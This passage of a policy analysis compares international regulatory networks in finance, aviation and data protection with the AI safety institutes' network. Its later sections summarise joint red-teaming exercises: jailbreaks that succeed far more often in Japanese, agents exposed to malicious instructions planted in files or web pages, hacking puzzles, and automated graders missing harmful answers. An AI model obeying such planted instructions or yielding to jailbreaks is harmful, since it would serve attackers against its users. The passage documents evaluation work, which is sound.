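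The EU's remedy was to add procedural rules through *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), which lawmakers adopted in November of that year. It harmonises how authorities handle complaints and provides for them to share a summary of the key issues. If the other authorities see the lead authority's thinking before it drafts a decision, they may discover a disagreement like the one over WhatsApp while it is still easy to settle. An authority that receives a cross-border complaint has six weeks to send it to the presumed lead, according to Arthur Cox, a law firm, and the Board can settle disputes about which authority is the lead.

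The lead authority also has deadlines. According to Eubelius' *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*, the political agreement that preceded the final text allowed 15 months for an investigation, plus up to 12 more if it is complex, and 12 months for a simple case. Even the longest limit, 27 months, is only a few months shorter than the whole WhatsApp case, but a deadline does at least give the other authorities a date on which to complain.

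Unlike the banking reform, the regulation leaves the national authority in charge. As the law firm Matheson points out, it covers only cases opened or complaints lodged after 2 April 2027, so it won't help with the existing backlog, and nobody can yet judge whether the deadlines work.

### One assessment for the whole world

Aviation authorities save a great deal of work through reliance, which means using another agency's assessment in place of their own. The authority in the country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies it, and others usually check selected points before accepting the result. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the certifying authority for the Boeing 737 MAX and approved the first version in March 2017.

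Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*. In both, a software system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's input, had activated.

The FAA then invited its foreign counterparts to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The resulting panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had 28 members from the FAA, nine other aviation authorities and NASA, plus an independent chair. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes a chain of reliance much longer than most foreign authorities can have realised.

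The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff who acted on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the review did not object to the practice itself. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of experienced engineers, and some of the Boeing staff reportedly worked under undue pressure. The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were therefore relying largely on Boeing.

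Boeing designed MCAS for one kind of manoeuvre and later adapted it for another, which made a fairly mild function much more aggressive. The certification papers were not kept up to date. In early 2016 a description of the system was removed from the draft pilots' manual without a formal process to ensure that all the relevant specialists agreed. As a result, the FAA board that set training requirements did not fully understand MCAS. The review thought the board would also not have known that it lacked necessary information, which is the same problem that secrecy creates in a network.

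FAA officials had at one point rightly asked whether many small changes from the previous 737 might add up to a need for more pilot training. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that the guidance did not require it, and in January 2016 the FAA accepted this. The review also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule on modified aircraft, which did not require them to analyse how all the changes interacted across the whole aircraft.

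Boeing assumed that pilots would react at once to unusual forces on the controls, and foreign authorities might have been more likely than the FAA to question this. The FAA requires 1,500 hours of flying experience before a major airline can hire a pilot, but some other countries require only a commercial licence for co-pilots. An Indonesian or Ethiopian reviewer had more reason to ask whether the assumption held for crews at home. Such a review would not have duplicated work in the sense that the AI Network's founders meant.

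Authorities that rely on each other's reviews are more likely to miss a dangerous fault than authorities that each do their own. If one review has a 10% chance of missing the fault, two reviews with unrelated errors have a 1% chance of both missing it. But if the second reviewer only reads the first one's conclusions, the chance stays at 10%, however many authorities sign off. In practice two reviews will share some errors, so the gain from a second independent review is smaller than tenfold, but it can still matter a lot when the fault kills people.

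### The four months between the crashes

Nine days after the Indonesian crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told crews how to respond if the tail's trim controls moved without a pilot's command, but it did not ground the aircraft. The review cast doubt on how much such instructions achieve. After Helios Airways Flight 522 crashed in 2005, the FAA had ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a particular alarm sounded. An FAA inspector was later aboard a 737 when the alarm went off, and the crew did not put on their masks.

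Any country could have banned the aircraft from its own airspace during those months. But other authorities had limited information, because international rules forbid participants in an accident investigation from releasing its findings without the consent of the country leading it. The review described third countries as "reliant on the State of Design to act in their interest". That state uses its own methods to decide how much risk is acceptable. The review's members recommended that after a fatal crash the FAA tolerate only 10–25% of its usual level of risk until a fix was ready.

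Reliance on the FAA broke down within three days of the second crash. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had given it data that would justify one. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite tracking data that suggested the two flights had behaved alike, and the United States followed within hours.

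The authority that knew the aircraft best was among the last to act. As in a stag hunt, each grounding made the next one easier, because no regulator would be alone if the aircraft turned out to be safe. But evidence about the crash was also arriving during those days, and its effect can't be separated from that of other countries' decisions. China's trade dispute with the United States may also have made it easier for China to move first.

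The main failure came earlier, when nobody outside the United States examined MCAS thoroughly. Whether this was a coordination failure depends on whether a second review was feasible. The European agency had the engineers for one, but it would have needed Boeing's documents and would have had to know that this part of the aircraft deserved attention, which was not obvious before the first crash. If the authorities had agreed in advance that one of them would always do a second review of new flight-control functions, each would have had little extra work. They had no such agreement, and they all had reason to assume that the FAA had done the work.

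Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety information to the FAA and tightens the agency's control over delegated staff. Foreign authorities also became less willing to rely on the FAA's judgment. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, but the European agency did its own review and waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights only in 2023. Regulators now duplicate more of each other's work, which manufacturers dislike.

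### Loyalty, bottlenecks and reliance compared

Bank supervisors and aviation authorities could both act alone, with almost opposite results. Governments used that freedom to divide Fortis. Aviation authorities did not use it until the second 737 MAX crash, when acting alone became the quickest way to ground the aircraft. Data protection authorities mostly could not act alone. A rule requiring members to wait for one another would have protected Fortis from a sudden Dutch exit, but it might have kept the 737 MAX flying until the FAA changed its position.

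Scarce resources partly explain these failures, but more in some cases than in others. The shortage of FAA engineers probably made the agency more dependent on Boeing, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested. The European supervisory committees had too few staff even to do much peer review, which was then at an early stage. In the Fortis case, however, the Dutch government found €16.8 billion in a few days, so it had the money for a joint rescue but no agreed way to share the cost.

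Stronger law does not reliably help either. The banking memorandum was the weakest of the three instruments, so its failure is unsurprising. But the GDPR is binding, allows a vote to overrule a member and permits large fines, and the WhatsApp case still took almost three years. In aviation, the central rule was also binding, and the FAA and Boeing followed it.

Honest disagreement played a part in every case. DNB and the CBFA differed over Fortis's condition, Ireland and its partners over how severely to punish, and the FAA and China over whether to ground an aircraft. Only the data protection authorities could settle the matter by vote, and they voted too rarely, and too late in each case, to prevent the delays. The four routes to inaction described earlier therefore overlap. Ireland was a bottleneck partly because its partners disagreed with it, and foreign authorities relied too heavily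 on the FAA partly because information did not reach them.

These three cases cannot be used to estimate how often networks fail, because they are famous for having gone wrong. They do suggest what problems different arrangements among AI institutes would risk. If Britain tested a new model for all ten members, the others could be left waiting for the British institute, as data protection authorities waited for the Irish one. They would also inherit any mistake in the British test. For example, the test might miss that a safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots did not allow for less experienced crews.

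If the British institute has only a week with a model before its launch, it may have to use the developer's own results for part of its report. An institute in Nairobi or Seoul that relied on that report would then be relying partly on the developer, and would need to know which results were the developer's.

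## Regulatory networks that got members to act

When a securities regulator suspects insider trading, it often finds that the orders came through a bank or broker abroad. It then needs the foreign regulator to obtain the account records, but that regulator may have no legal power to demand them or pass them on. Regulators used to arrange this help through bilateral agreements. Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*, a reprinted press release from 2022, says that having so many separate agreements was cumbersome.

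In May 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the regulators' worldwide association, endorsed a single memorandum that any member could apply to sign. It is not legally binding, and according to IOSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its terms compile resolutions that members had already adopted. It still differs from the shallow promises that Downs and colleagues described, because IOSCO does not let a regulator sign until it has checked that the regulator can do what it promises, and many could not.

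### How IOSCO screened its members

An applicant answers nine questions about its legal powers and attaches the laws behind each answer. It has to show, for example, that it can obtain records and take statements, that secrecy laws do not block it, and that it can share information with foreign regulators and keep what they send confidential. One of seven verification teams checks the answers against the laws and may return with questions several times. The teams' members have experience of enforcement and cross-border cases. The team reports to a screening group drawn from existing signatories, and the chairs of three IOSCO bodies make the final decision. The applicant can comment on the draft report and appeal against the decision. The process usually takes several months.

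IOSCO keeps two public lists. Regulators that pass its screening go on Appendix A, the list of signatories. A regulator that fails can ask to go on a list attached to Appendix B, which names members that have committed to seeking the powers they lack. This gives a willing regulator some credit while it waits for its parliament to change the law. The screening also identifies the exact law that prevents the regulator from signing, so the regulator can show its finance minister what needs to change.

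By about the middle of 2010, 67 regulators had signed. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross-border market misconduct* reported that another 43 had gone through the screening but still had legal obstacles to remove. About two fifths of those that had completed the screening therefore could not yet meet the memorandum's requirements. That year IOSCO gave them until 1 January 2013 to qualify and decided to publish the names of members that had not applied.

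When the deadline passed, IOSCO published a list of every member that had not signed. By September 2013 there were 97 signatories, but 28 members had still not signed. IOSCO (2013) then set dates for a series of penalties.

| Date | What happened to members that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | They could no longer nominate anyone for a leadership post, and other members were to consider extra precautions with firms linked to their countries |
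| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO asked them to give up any leadership posts they held |
| 30 June 2014 | They lost their places on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | They lost their votes |

Most of these penalties did not hurt the other members, so the signatories, unlike members in Barrett's model, were not tempted to forgive. The extra precautions could do more damage. Hong Kong's regulator already tied stock exchange listings by overseas companies to the memorandum, according to Investment Executive, so a regulator that stayed outside could make it harder for companies from its country to raise money. IOSCO also offered the laggards technical help with the legal changes.

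### What the memorandum achieved

IOSCO's own counts show strong growth in both membership and use.

| Period | Signatories | Requests or exchanges in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 56 (2003) |
| 2010 | 67 | 1,624 |
| 2013 | 97 | 2,374 (2012) |
| 2022 | 129 | 5,532 (2021) |
| 2024 | 130 | 6,359 |

Thirty regulators signed between the middle of 2010 and September 2013, after IOSCO had set the deadline but before any penalty took effect. Some would probably have signed anyway, since many were already changing their laws when IOSCO set the deadline. Three more signed in just over a month around the start of 2014, when the first penalties were in force. At the end of 2024, only seven full members of IOSCO had not signed, and six of those were on the second list.

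The penalties may have worked indirectly. Freshfields' *IOSCO adopts stick over carrot approach towards non-cooperative regulators* relayed a claim that many of the 28 holdouts wanted to sign but could not because of strict data privacy laws at home. If that is right, they were not free riding, and losing their votes gave them an argument to use when asking their legislators for the powers they needed to sign.

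The number of requests grew little faster than the number of pairs of regulators that could make them. Two regulators can use the memorandum only if both have signed it, so the rise from 67 signatories in 2010 to 130 in 2024 increased the number of pairs 3.8 times, from 2,211 to 8,385. Requests grew 3.9 times, which means the average pair was hardly any busier. Cross-border trading also grew over the same years. The counts do not show how many requests got a useful answer. Until October 2024, IOSCO had no compliance handbook with timeframes for dealing with signatories that fail to meet their obligations.

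IOSCO's attempt to repeat the method was a better test of it. In 2017 IOSCO opened an enhanced memorandum, which calls for additional enforcement powers. Three regulators joined the 27 existing signatories in May 2025, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. The new memorandum therefore had 30 signatories after eight years, compared with 67 for the original at the same age. Because uptake was slow, IOSCO set up a working group to find out why eligible members were not applying.

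Both memorandums involved screening, so screening alone does not bring members in quickly. The later one required more of regulators, and those that had signed the original could already get much of the help they needed. IOSCO also put less pressure on them to sign the later one. It had resolved in 2005 that new members would have to sign the original, but regulators can keep using the original for as long as they like.

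The original had other advantages. IOSCO began work on it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments were unusually willing to relax financial secrecy. The American SEC was a powerful sponsor and had already been pressing foreign partners to seek the same kinds of powers. Signing also benefited each signatory, which gained the right to ask for help as well as the duty to give it. Finally, IOSCO could screen applicants for the necessary legal powers, which most AI institutes do not have.

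Regulators can agree relatively easily on the goal of catching fraudsters, and Verdier counted this among the things that networks do well. But the 43 regulators that failed their first screening needed changes to secrecy laws that banks and their customers may have valued. Most of them got those changes, though it is hard to say how many countries would have changed their laws without IOSCO.

### The money-laundering task force

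A country can keep lax rules on money laundering and profit from the deposits while other countries suffer the crime, so its government may not want to cooperate. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has to deal with such governments but cannot fine them. It sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and periodically reviews how countries apply them, as Lawfare explains.

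Officials from other governments carry out the peer review. They study the country's laws, visit for a couple of weeks and draft a report, which the task force or one of its regional partners debates and publishes. The report rates the country on 40 recommendations about laws and institutions. Since 2013 it has also rated the country on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. A country with poor ratings normally has about a year to improve before the task force considers listing it.

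The task force announces changes to its lists three times a year. The grey list contains countries that have serious weaknesses but are working with the task force to correct them under an agreed plan. The blacklist contains countries that are not cooperating, and the task force asks all other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. In February 2021 there were 19 countries on the grey list, while Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) describes listing as a case-by-case process with debate and repeated extensions. To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and pass an inspection.

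Grey-listing is supposed to put pressure on countries through private banks, since it carries no formal restrictions on transactions. A bank that deals with customers in a listed country has to spend more on checks and runs a greater risk of trouble with its own regulator, so it may drop those customers. An investor with little time to study Albanian or Ugandan law may also treat the list as a measure of risk.

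In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) calls this market enforcement. It works only if investors believe the list and countries compete for their money. Under those conditions, it also removes much of the second-order problem, because banks impose the punishment to protect themselves and no government has to bear the burden. Morse tested the argument on laws against terrorist financing and found that listing pushed governments towards complying with the task force's standards. According to Kida and Paetzold, she also looked at 39 countries between 2010 and 2015, ten of them listed, and found a fall of around 15–16% in bank inflows.

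### How much does a listing cost?

Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund, tried to measure the loss of foreign capital more broadly. They began with quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Missing data reduced the sample for their main estimate to 81 countries, of which 28 had been on the grey list.

Countries that get into trouble with the task force may have other troubles that frighten investors, such as a falling credit rating. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables to account for this, far too many for an ordinary regression. They used a technique called double-selection lasso, which has three steps:

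1. A lasso, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to its accuracy, finds the variables that best predict capital inflows.
2. Another lasso finds those that best predict whether a country is on the grey list.
3. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of listing, controlling for every variable that either lasso selected.

Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP as a result (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). The estimate compares inflows from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it with inflows at other times, as a share of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, that is about $1.9 billion less foreign capital per quarter. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans fell by roughly similar amounts.

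This is a very large effect. During the global financial crisis, only a quarter of the emerging and developing economies in the data had a larger quarterly decline. But the estimate depends on the period chosen, and drops to 4.8% with a window of one quarter on either side of the announcement. Listings make up only about 0.7% of the observations, although the result held after several attempts to rebalance the sample. The method also cannot control for unmeasured factors, such as rumours of a banking scandal that reached investors and the task force at the same time.

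Earlier studies mostly found smaller effects. Kida and Paetzold cite one on 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect on bank flows, and another on Latin America and the Caribbean that found direct investment fell by only 0.3–0.4% of GDP. A study of payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, points out that firms may adjust while the task force is still evaluating a country, which makes the effect at the moment of listing look smaller. One method in the paper, which tests for a sudden change in flows at the listing date, puts the drop in inflows at 1.2–1.4 percentage points, far below Kida and Paetzold's estimate. Only 40–70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen relationships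 they have closed. Because some of the loss persists, countries have a good reason to avoid being listed but a weaker reason to get off the list once they are on it.

In their working paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) add to earlier findings that cast doubt on the market explanation, and they doubt that markets explain the task force's influence at all. Governments could be responding to embarrassment, pressure from powerful countries or advice they receive during the review. They could also be responding to a market punishment that they expect but that rarely comes. A finance minister who believes the IMF's estimate of 7.6% has a strong reason to change the law, even if the true figure is closer to 1%.

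A listing probably reduces capital inflows, but by how much is very uncertain. The case that lists change laws is stronger than the case that they do so through banks.

### Objections to the lists

A government can pass the recommended law and never use it. The task force started rating outcomes in 2013 because it was worried about this. Those ratings make empty compliance harder, but a country can still produce prosecutions and bank reports just for the assessors to count. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so nobody can check whether the laws have reduced it by much.

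Poor countries bear much of the burden. The grey list of February 2021 included Burkina Faso, Uganda, Yemen and Zimbabwe. Governments there have to find lawyers, investigators and bank supervisors to carry out their plans, possibly at the expense of more urgent work. If foreign banks leave, families that depend on money from relatives abroad may suffer for weaknesses they did not cause. The task force can reply that weak controls also hurt poor countries, since corrupt officials use them to move stolen money. That justifies helping these countries improve, but does not necessarily justify a penalty that falls on everyone who lives in them.

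The task force has also used its lists mainly on non-members. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories, none of which was a member at the time. All 19 countries on the 2021 grey list were non-members too, although most belonged to its regional partner bodies. The listed countries had much less say over the standards than the governments that wrote them.

The task force can put its own members on the grey list, as it did with Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But the strongest members have less to fear. In 2016 the United States received the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, because people could set up American companies without naming the owners, yet the task force did not list it. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from an ownership register that Congress had created to close the gap. Banks could hardly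 treat the United States as too risky to deal with, so the market mechanism works best against countries that the financial system can do without.

The task force took on a hard problem and got many governments to adopt laws they had shown little interest in. However, it had the support of the largest economies and mostly pressured small ones, which is coercion more than coordination. This approach helps when a few permissive countries can undermine everyone else's rules, but it helps little when the country causing the delay is one of the large economies backing it.

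### Publishing who is late

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members come from 27 jurisdictions, writes standards for how much capital banks must have. Capital is mainly money from a bank's shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The standards have no legal force until each member puts them into its own law. The committee publishes information about what its members have done but takes no further action, such as putting members on a grey list.

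The committee does this in two main ways. It has a colour-coded dashboard that shows which members have adopted each standard. It also compares each member's rules with the text of the standard and publishes a report on each assessment. Between 2012 and 2016 it reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital, and by the end of 2025 it had done the same for three further standards on liquidity and large exposures.

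The Basel Committee's assessments of members' rules led to many corrections. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* counted 98 flaws in those rules and found that members had addressed most of them, although some members were slow to act. Pointing out a badly drafted clause often helps the member, but a member may want to keep a deliberate departure. In 2014 the committee gave the EU's capital rules its second-lowest grade, partly because they exempted certain derivatives with non-financial companies, but the EU wanted that exemption and kept it.

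The final part of Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, was a harder test. The committee published most of it in December 2017 and the rules on market risk, the risk of losses from trading, in January 2019. One important element, the output floor, limits how far large banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models to calculate how risky their assets are. A bank's figure for risk-weighted assets can be at most 27.5% below the one from the standard method. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's own models give £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion.

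Few members applied these rules by the deadline of 1 January 2023, which had already been pushed back a year because of the pandemic. In mid-2024 the committee's oversight body expected about two thirds of members to have applied all or most of the rules by the end of that year, and the rest planned to follow in 2025, according to Risk & Compliance's *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard* (2024). But in March 2026 only about 75% of members had applied the rules or were about to, and the rest still only planned to, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

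Members adopted some parts much more widely than others. At the end of September 2025, the Basel Committee found that the output floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions, while the market-risk rules were in force in nearly 40%.

### Waiting for Washington

The market-risk rules show how the delays spread. The EU applied the rest of the rules in January 2025 but had already postponed these by the full two years its law allowed. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* reports that in June 2026 the European Commission adopted further changes for the three years from January 2027, including a multiplier to offset increases in banks' capital requirements. Finance News Network's *European Commission Delays Bank Capital Reforms* explains that the Commission wanted time to see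 what the United States and Britain would do. The Commission had also agreed the measure with the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority, so politicians were not overruling the supervisors.

The American regulators had given the Commission little guidance. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the US proposal had no deadline for banks to comply. The regulators had also rejected the output floor, which left the EU with difficult decisions about its own, according to Wilkes (2026) in *Europe's next chore*. Also in May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission was planning permanent changes to its market-risk rules to keep European banks level with American ones.

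Whether this is a coordination failure depends on what each government wants. If the EU and the United States would each prefer to apply the full rules if the other did, they are in a stag hunt and both are waiting. The Commission's statements fit this description of the EU. But a government that rejects the output floor outright seems to prefer weaker rules whatever others do. In that case, one powerful member is getting the result it wants, and the others can only decide whether to go ahead without it. Most of them went ahead on credit risk. They were more reluctant on market risk, probably because large trading banks compete directly across borders, so a country that moves alone puts its own banks at a clearer disadvantage.

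The Basel Committee's dashboard could not stop governments from waiting for one another, because they were not hiding their delays. It may even have encouraged some of the waiting, since a public record of missed dates gives each government less reason to expect the others to move. Market pressure also worked against the committee. Banks penalize countries that ignore the money-laundering task force because those countries are risky to deal with. But when a country delays Basel III, its banks can hold less capital, so they have a strong reason to encourage their government to keep waiting.

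Not all banks lose from the new rules. Mok (November 2026) reported in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Lloyds expected to benefit in two ways from the British version, while higher risk-weighted assets at Barclays could erode relief from another requirement, so it is difficult to treat a country's banks as one lobby. But banks with large trading businesses are usually big enough to get a minister's attention.

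Published monitoring therefore worked best where members already meant to comply and needed someone to check the details. It worked much worse on rules that would have been expensive for important banks. The committee is now starting two more rounds of assessments, which will cover these rules, and expects to publish its reports on the EU and the United States in 2027 and 2029. The EU's temporary market-risk measures will be in their final year when the later reports appear.

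## What the AI network has done since 2024

The AI institutes have no detailed rules of the kind the Basel Committee can check country by country, so their joint work is the best evidence of whether they coordinate. Between November 2024 and July 2026, that work consisted mainly of three joint testing exercises, a list of agreed principles and one guidance document. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes evaluate the same AI model or agent with an agreed method and compare results. These exercises require engineers and computing time, so they are better evidence of coordination than a communiqué.

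### One model, three scores

The first exercise was a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the members knew that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. They wanted to see what happens when different institutes try to run the same test.

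The institutes got different scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore first scored the model at 89.9%, while the published British and American figures are 94.8% and 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. The engineers then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how each institute's software picked out the final answer and how long a response it allowed. Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

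A second test caught a mistake in Singapore's first test. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its first result. A second review of the 737 MAX might also have caught a mistake in the first review.

The institutes could not resolve their next disagreement by fixing bugs. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that can't be answered from the text, to check whether a model makes up an answer. The F1 score in the table below combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives.

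| Institute | How it prompted the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Four worked examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | No examples, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The American team had spent extra time improving its prompts for this benchmark. Its score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Both are reasonable to measure, but if a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. *Safer together* had suggested mutual recognition of tests, which would require the institutes to agree on a test's purpose as well as its questions.

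The American team also ran a third benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written its worked examples only in English, which may have contributed to the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise followed within months. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to a first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). All ten members except the United States took part in the exercise.

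The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They used about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). Singapore ran the tests in every language, and its partners translated prompts and graded responses in the languages they knew. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

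On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Average results in every language were within about 10–15% of English, but one model was much more vulnerable to jailbreaking in Japanese. In the Japanese institute's own tests, jailbreaking prompts worked on that model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a difference that an institute testing only in English would have missed.

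The Kenyan institute graded the Swahili responses, on which the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. The earlier reasoning about privileged groups gave no reason to expect Britain to pay for such a test, and Kenya might have struggled to build the whole test alone. The test is one of the clearest cases of members getting something from the Network that they probably would not have produced separately.

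Singapore had a third AI model grade every response, and people then checked its verdicts. The grading model and the human graders disagreed most often in Japanese, 18.9% of the time. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grading model had detected only the warning. In the main Japanese test, human graders rejected 111 of 800 responses. The grading model rejected only 52 of those, and none that the human graders had accepted. An institute that relies on a partner's safety score therefore needs to know whether a person or a machine did the grading.

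Human graders also disagreed. The English and French answers to a question about disabling copyright protection were similar, but only the French grader thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, because the poem's copyright had expired there. But in more than 80% of the cases where a model's verdict differed between English and another language, the model had actually given a different answer.

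### From chatbots to agents

The institutes published their third exercise in July 2025, alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). It dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. The same nine members took part.

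Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal requests. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A third kind was easy to carry out carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

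One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, well below the chatbots' results in the second exercise. The models and tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough. The pass rate also mixes safety with competence, because an agent that could not work its tools failed the task even if it did no harm. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. The automated judges did worse than before, disagreeing with people about 23% and 28% of the time.

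Britain led the other half, which covered cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU bodies gave two further models sets of hacking puzzles, and each body changed different settings to see which ones affected performance. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in an attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), hardly helped.

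Faults in the tests may have mattered more. On one of the two puzzle sets, signs of trouble such as missing files and timeouts appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle listed the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error alone ruined four of ten attempts. Mistakes like these could make a dangerous model look harmless.

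Seah and colleagues found that Model E performed worse when the testers made its word choice more random, while Model F was unaffected. The institutes' own summary, *International joint testing exercise*, published on the website of Britain's AI Security Institute, reverses the results for the two models. An institute that read only the summary could draw the wrong lesson for its next test.

### Who did the work

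These exercises show little sign of free riding. The reports name 46 contributors to the second exercise and 70 to the third, and every participating member did identifiable work. For instance, France tried another way of instructing the automated judge, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and South Korea tested models of different sizes. The institutes also learned from one exercise to the next. Japan's team had pointed out that human graders could see the automated judge's verdict before giving their own, so in the third exercise Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet.

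Singapore has one of the smaller institutes but did more than its share of the work, possibly because it wants others to use its testing software, Moonshot. Britain has a rival product, Inspect. In the third exercise, Singapore and Britain each ran their half on their own software, and the Network has since recommended both. This avoids a battle-of-the-sexes game, in which both countries want a common standard but each prefers its own, but it means maintaining two systems and checking that they give the same results.

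The exercises also involved little that was politically difficult. The first two used models that anyone could download, and the reports on the second and third do not identify which model got which score. Most of the questions came from public benchmarks. No institute had to share a secret or embarrass a developer in its own country, and a late result would not have let a dangerous model onto the market. The exercises therefore show that the institutes can do technical work together, but are weak evidence of how the institutes would handle an alarming finding.

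Neither report explains why the United States was missing. The second exercise took place around the change of administration in January 2025, and *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) had already noted concerns about the American institute's future. That timing fits a domestic cause better than a quarrel within the Network. The other nine went ahead, running the hacking puzzles on code that the American center had published.

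### A new name and a list of principles

The United States hosted the Network again in December 2025, when members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported that a draft document described the change as a "re-focus". The UK government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

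In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. They also agreed that tests should take account of different languages and cultures, and no institute seems likely to object to any of these points.

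The open questions were more likely to divide them:

- whether a test should rest on a theory of how the model could cause real harm
- what to prioritise when time and money are short
- what information to share and what to withhold
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its filters and tools, instead of the model alone

Britain promised more detailed guidance later in the year, and the Network completed it by July, in time for a meeting in Seoul. Three institutes had meanwhile published papers on the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, France about priorities and Canada about sharing information. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as weapons-related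 test data and working jailbreaks.

Having one named author for each question is a good way to address the volunteer's dilemma, whether or not the coordinator arranged it. But each of these papers gives the views of a single institute, and the British account lists no papers on theories of harm or report templates.

### What the guidance covers

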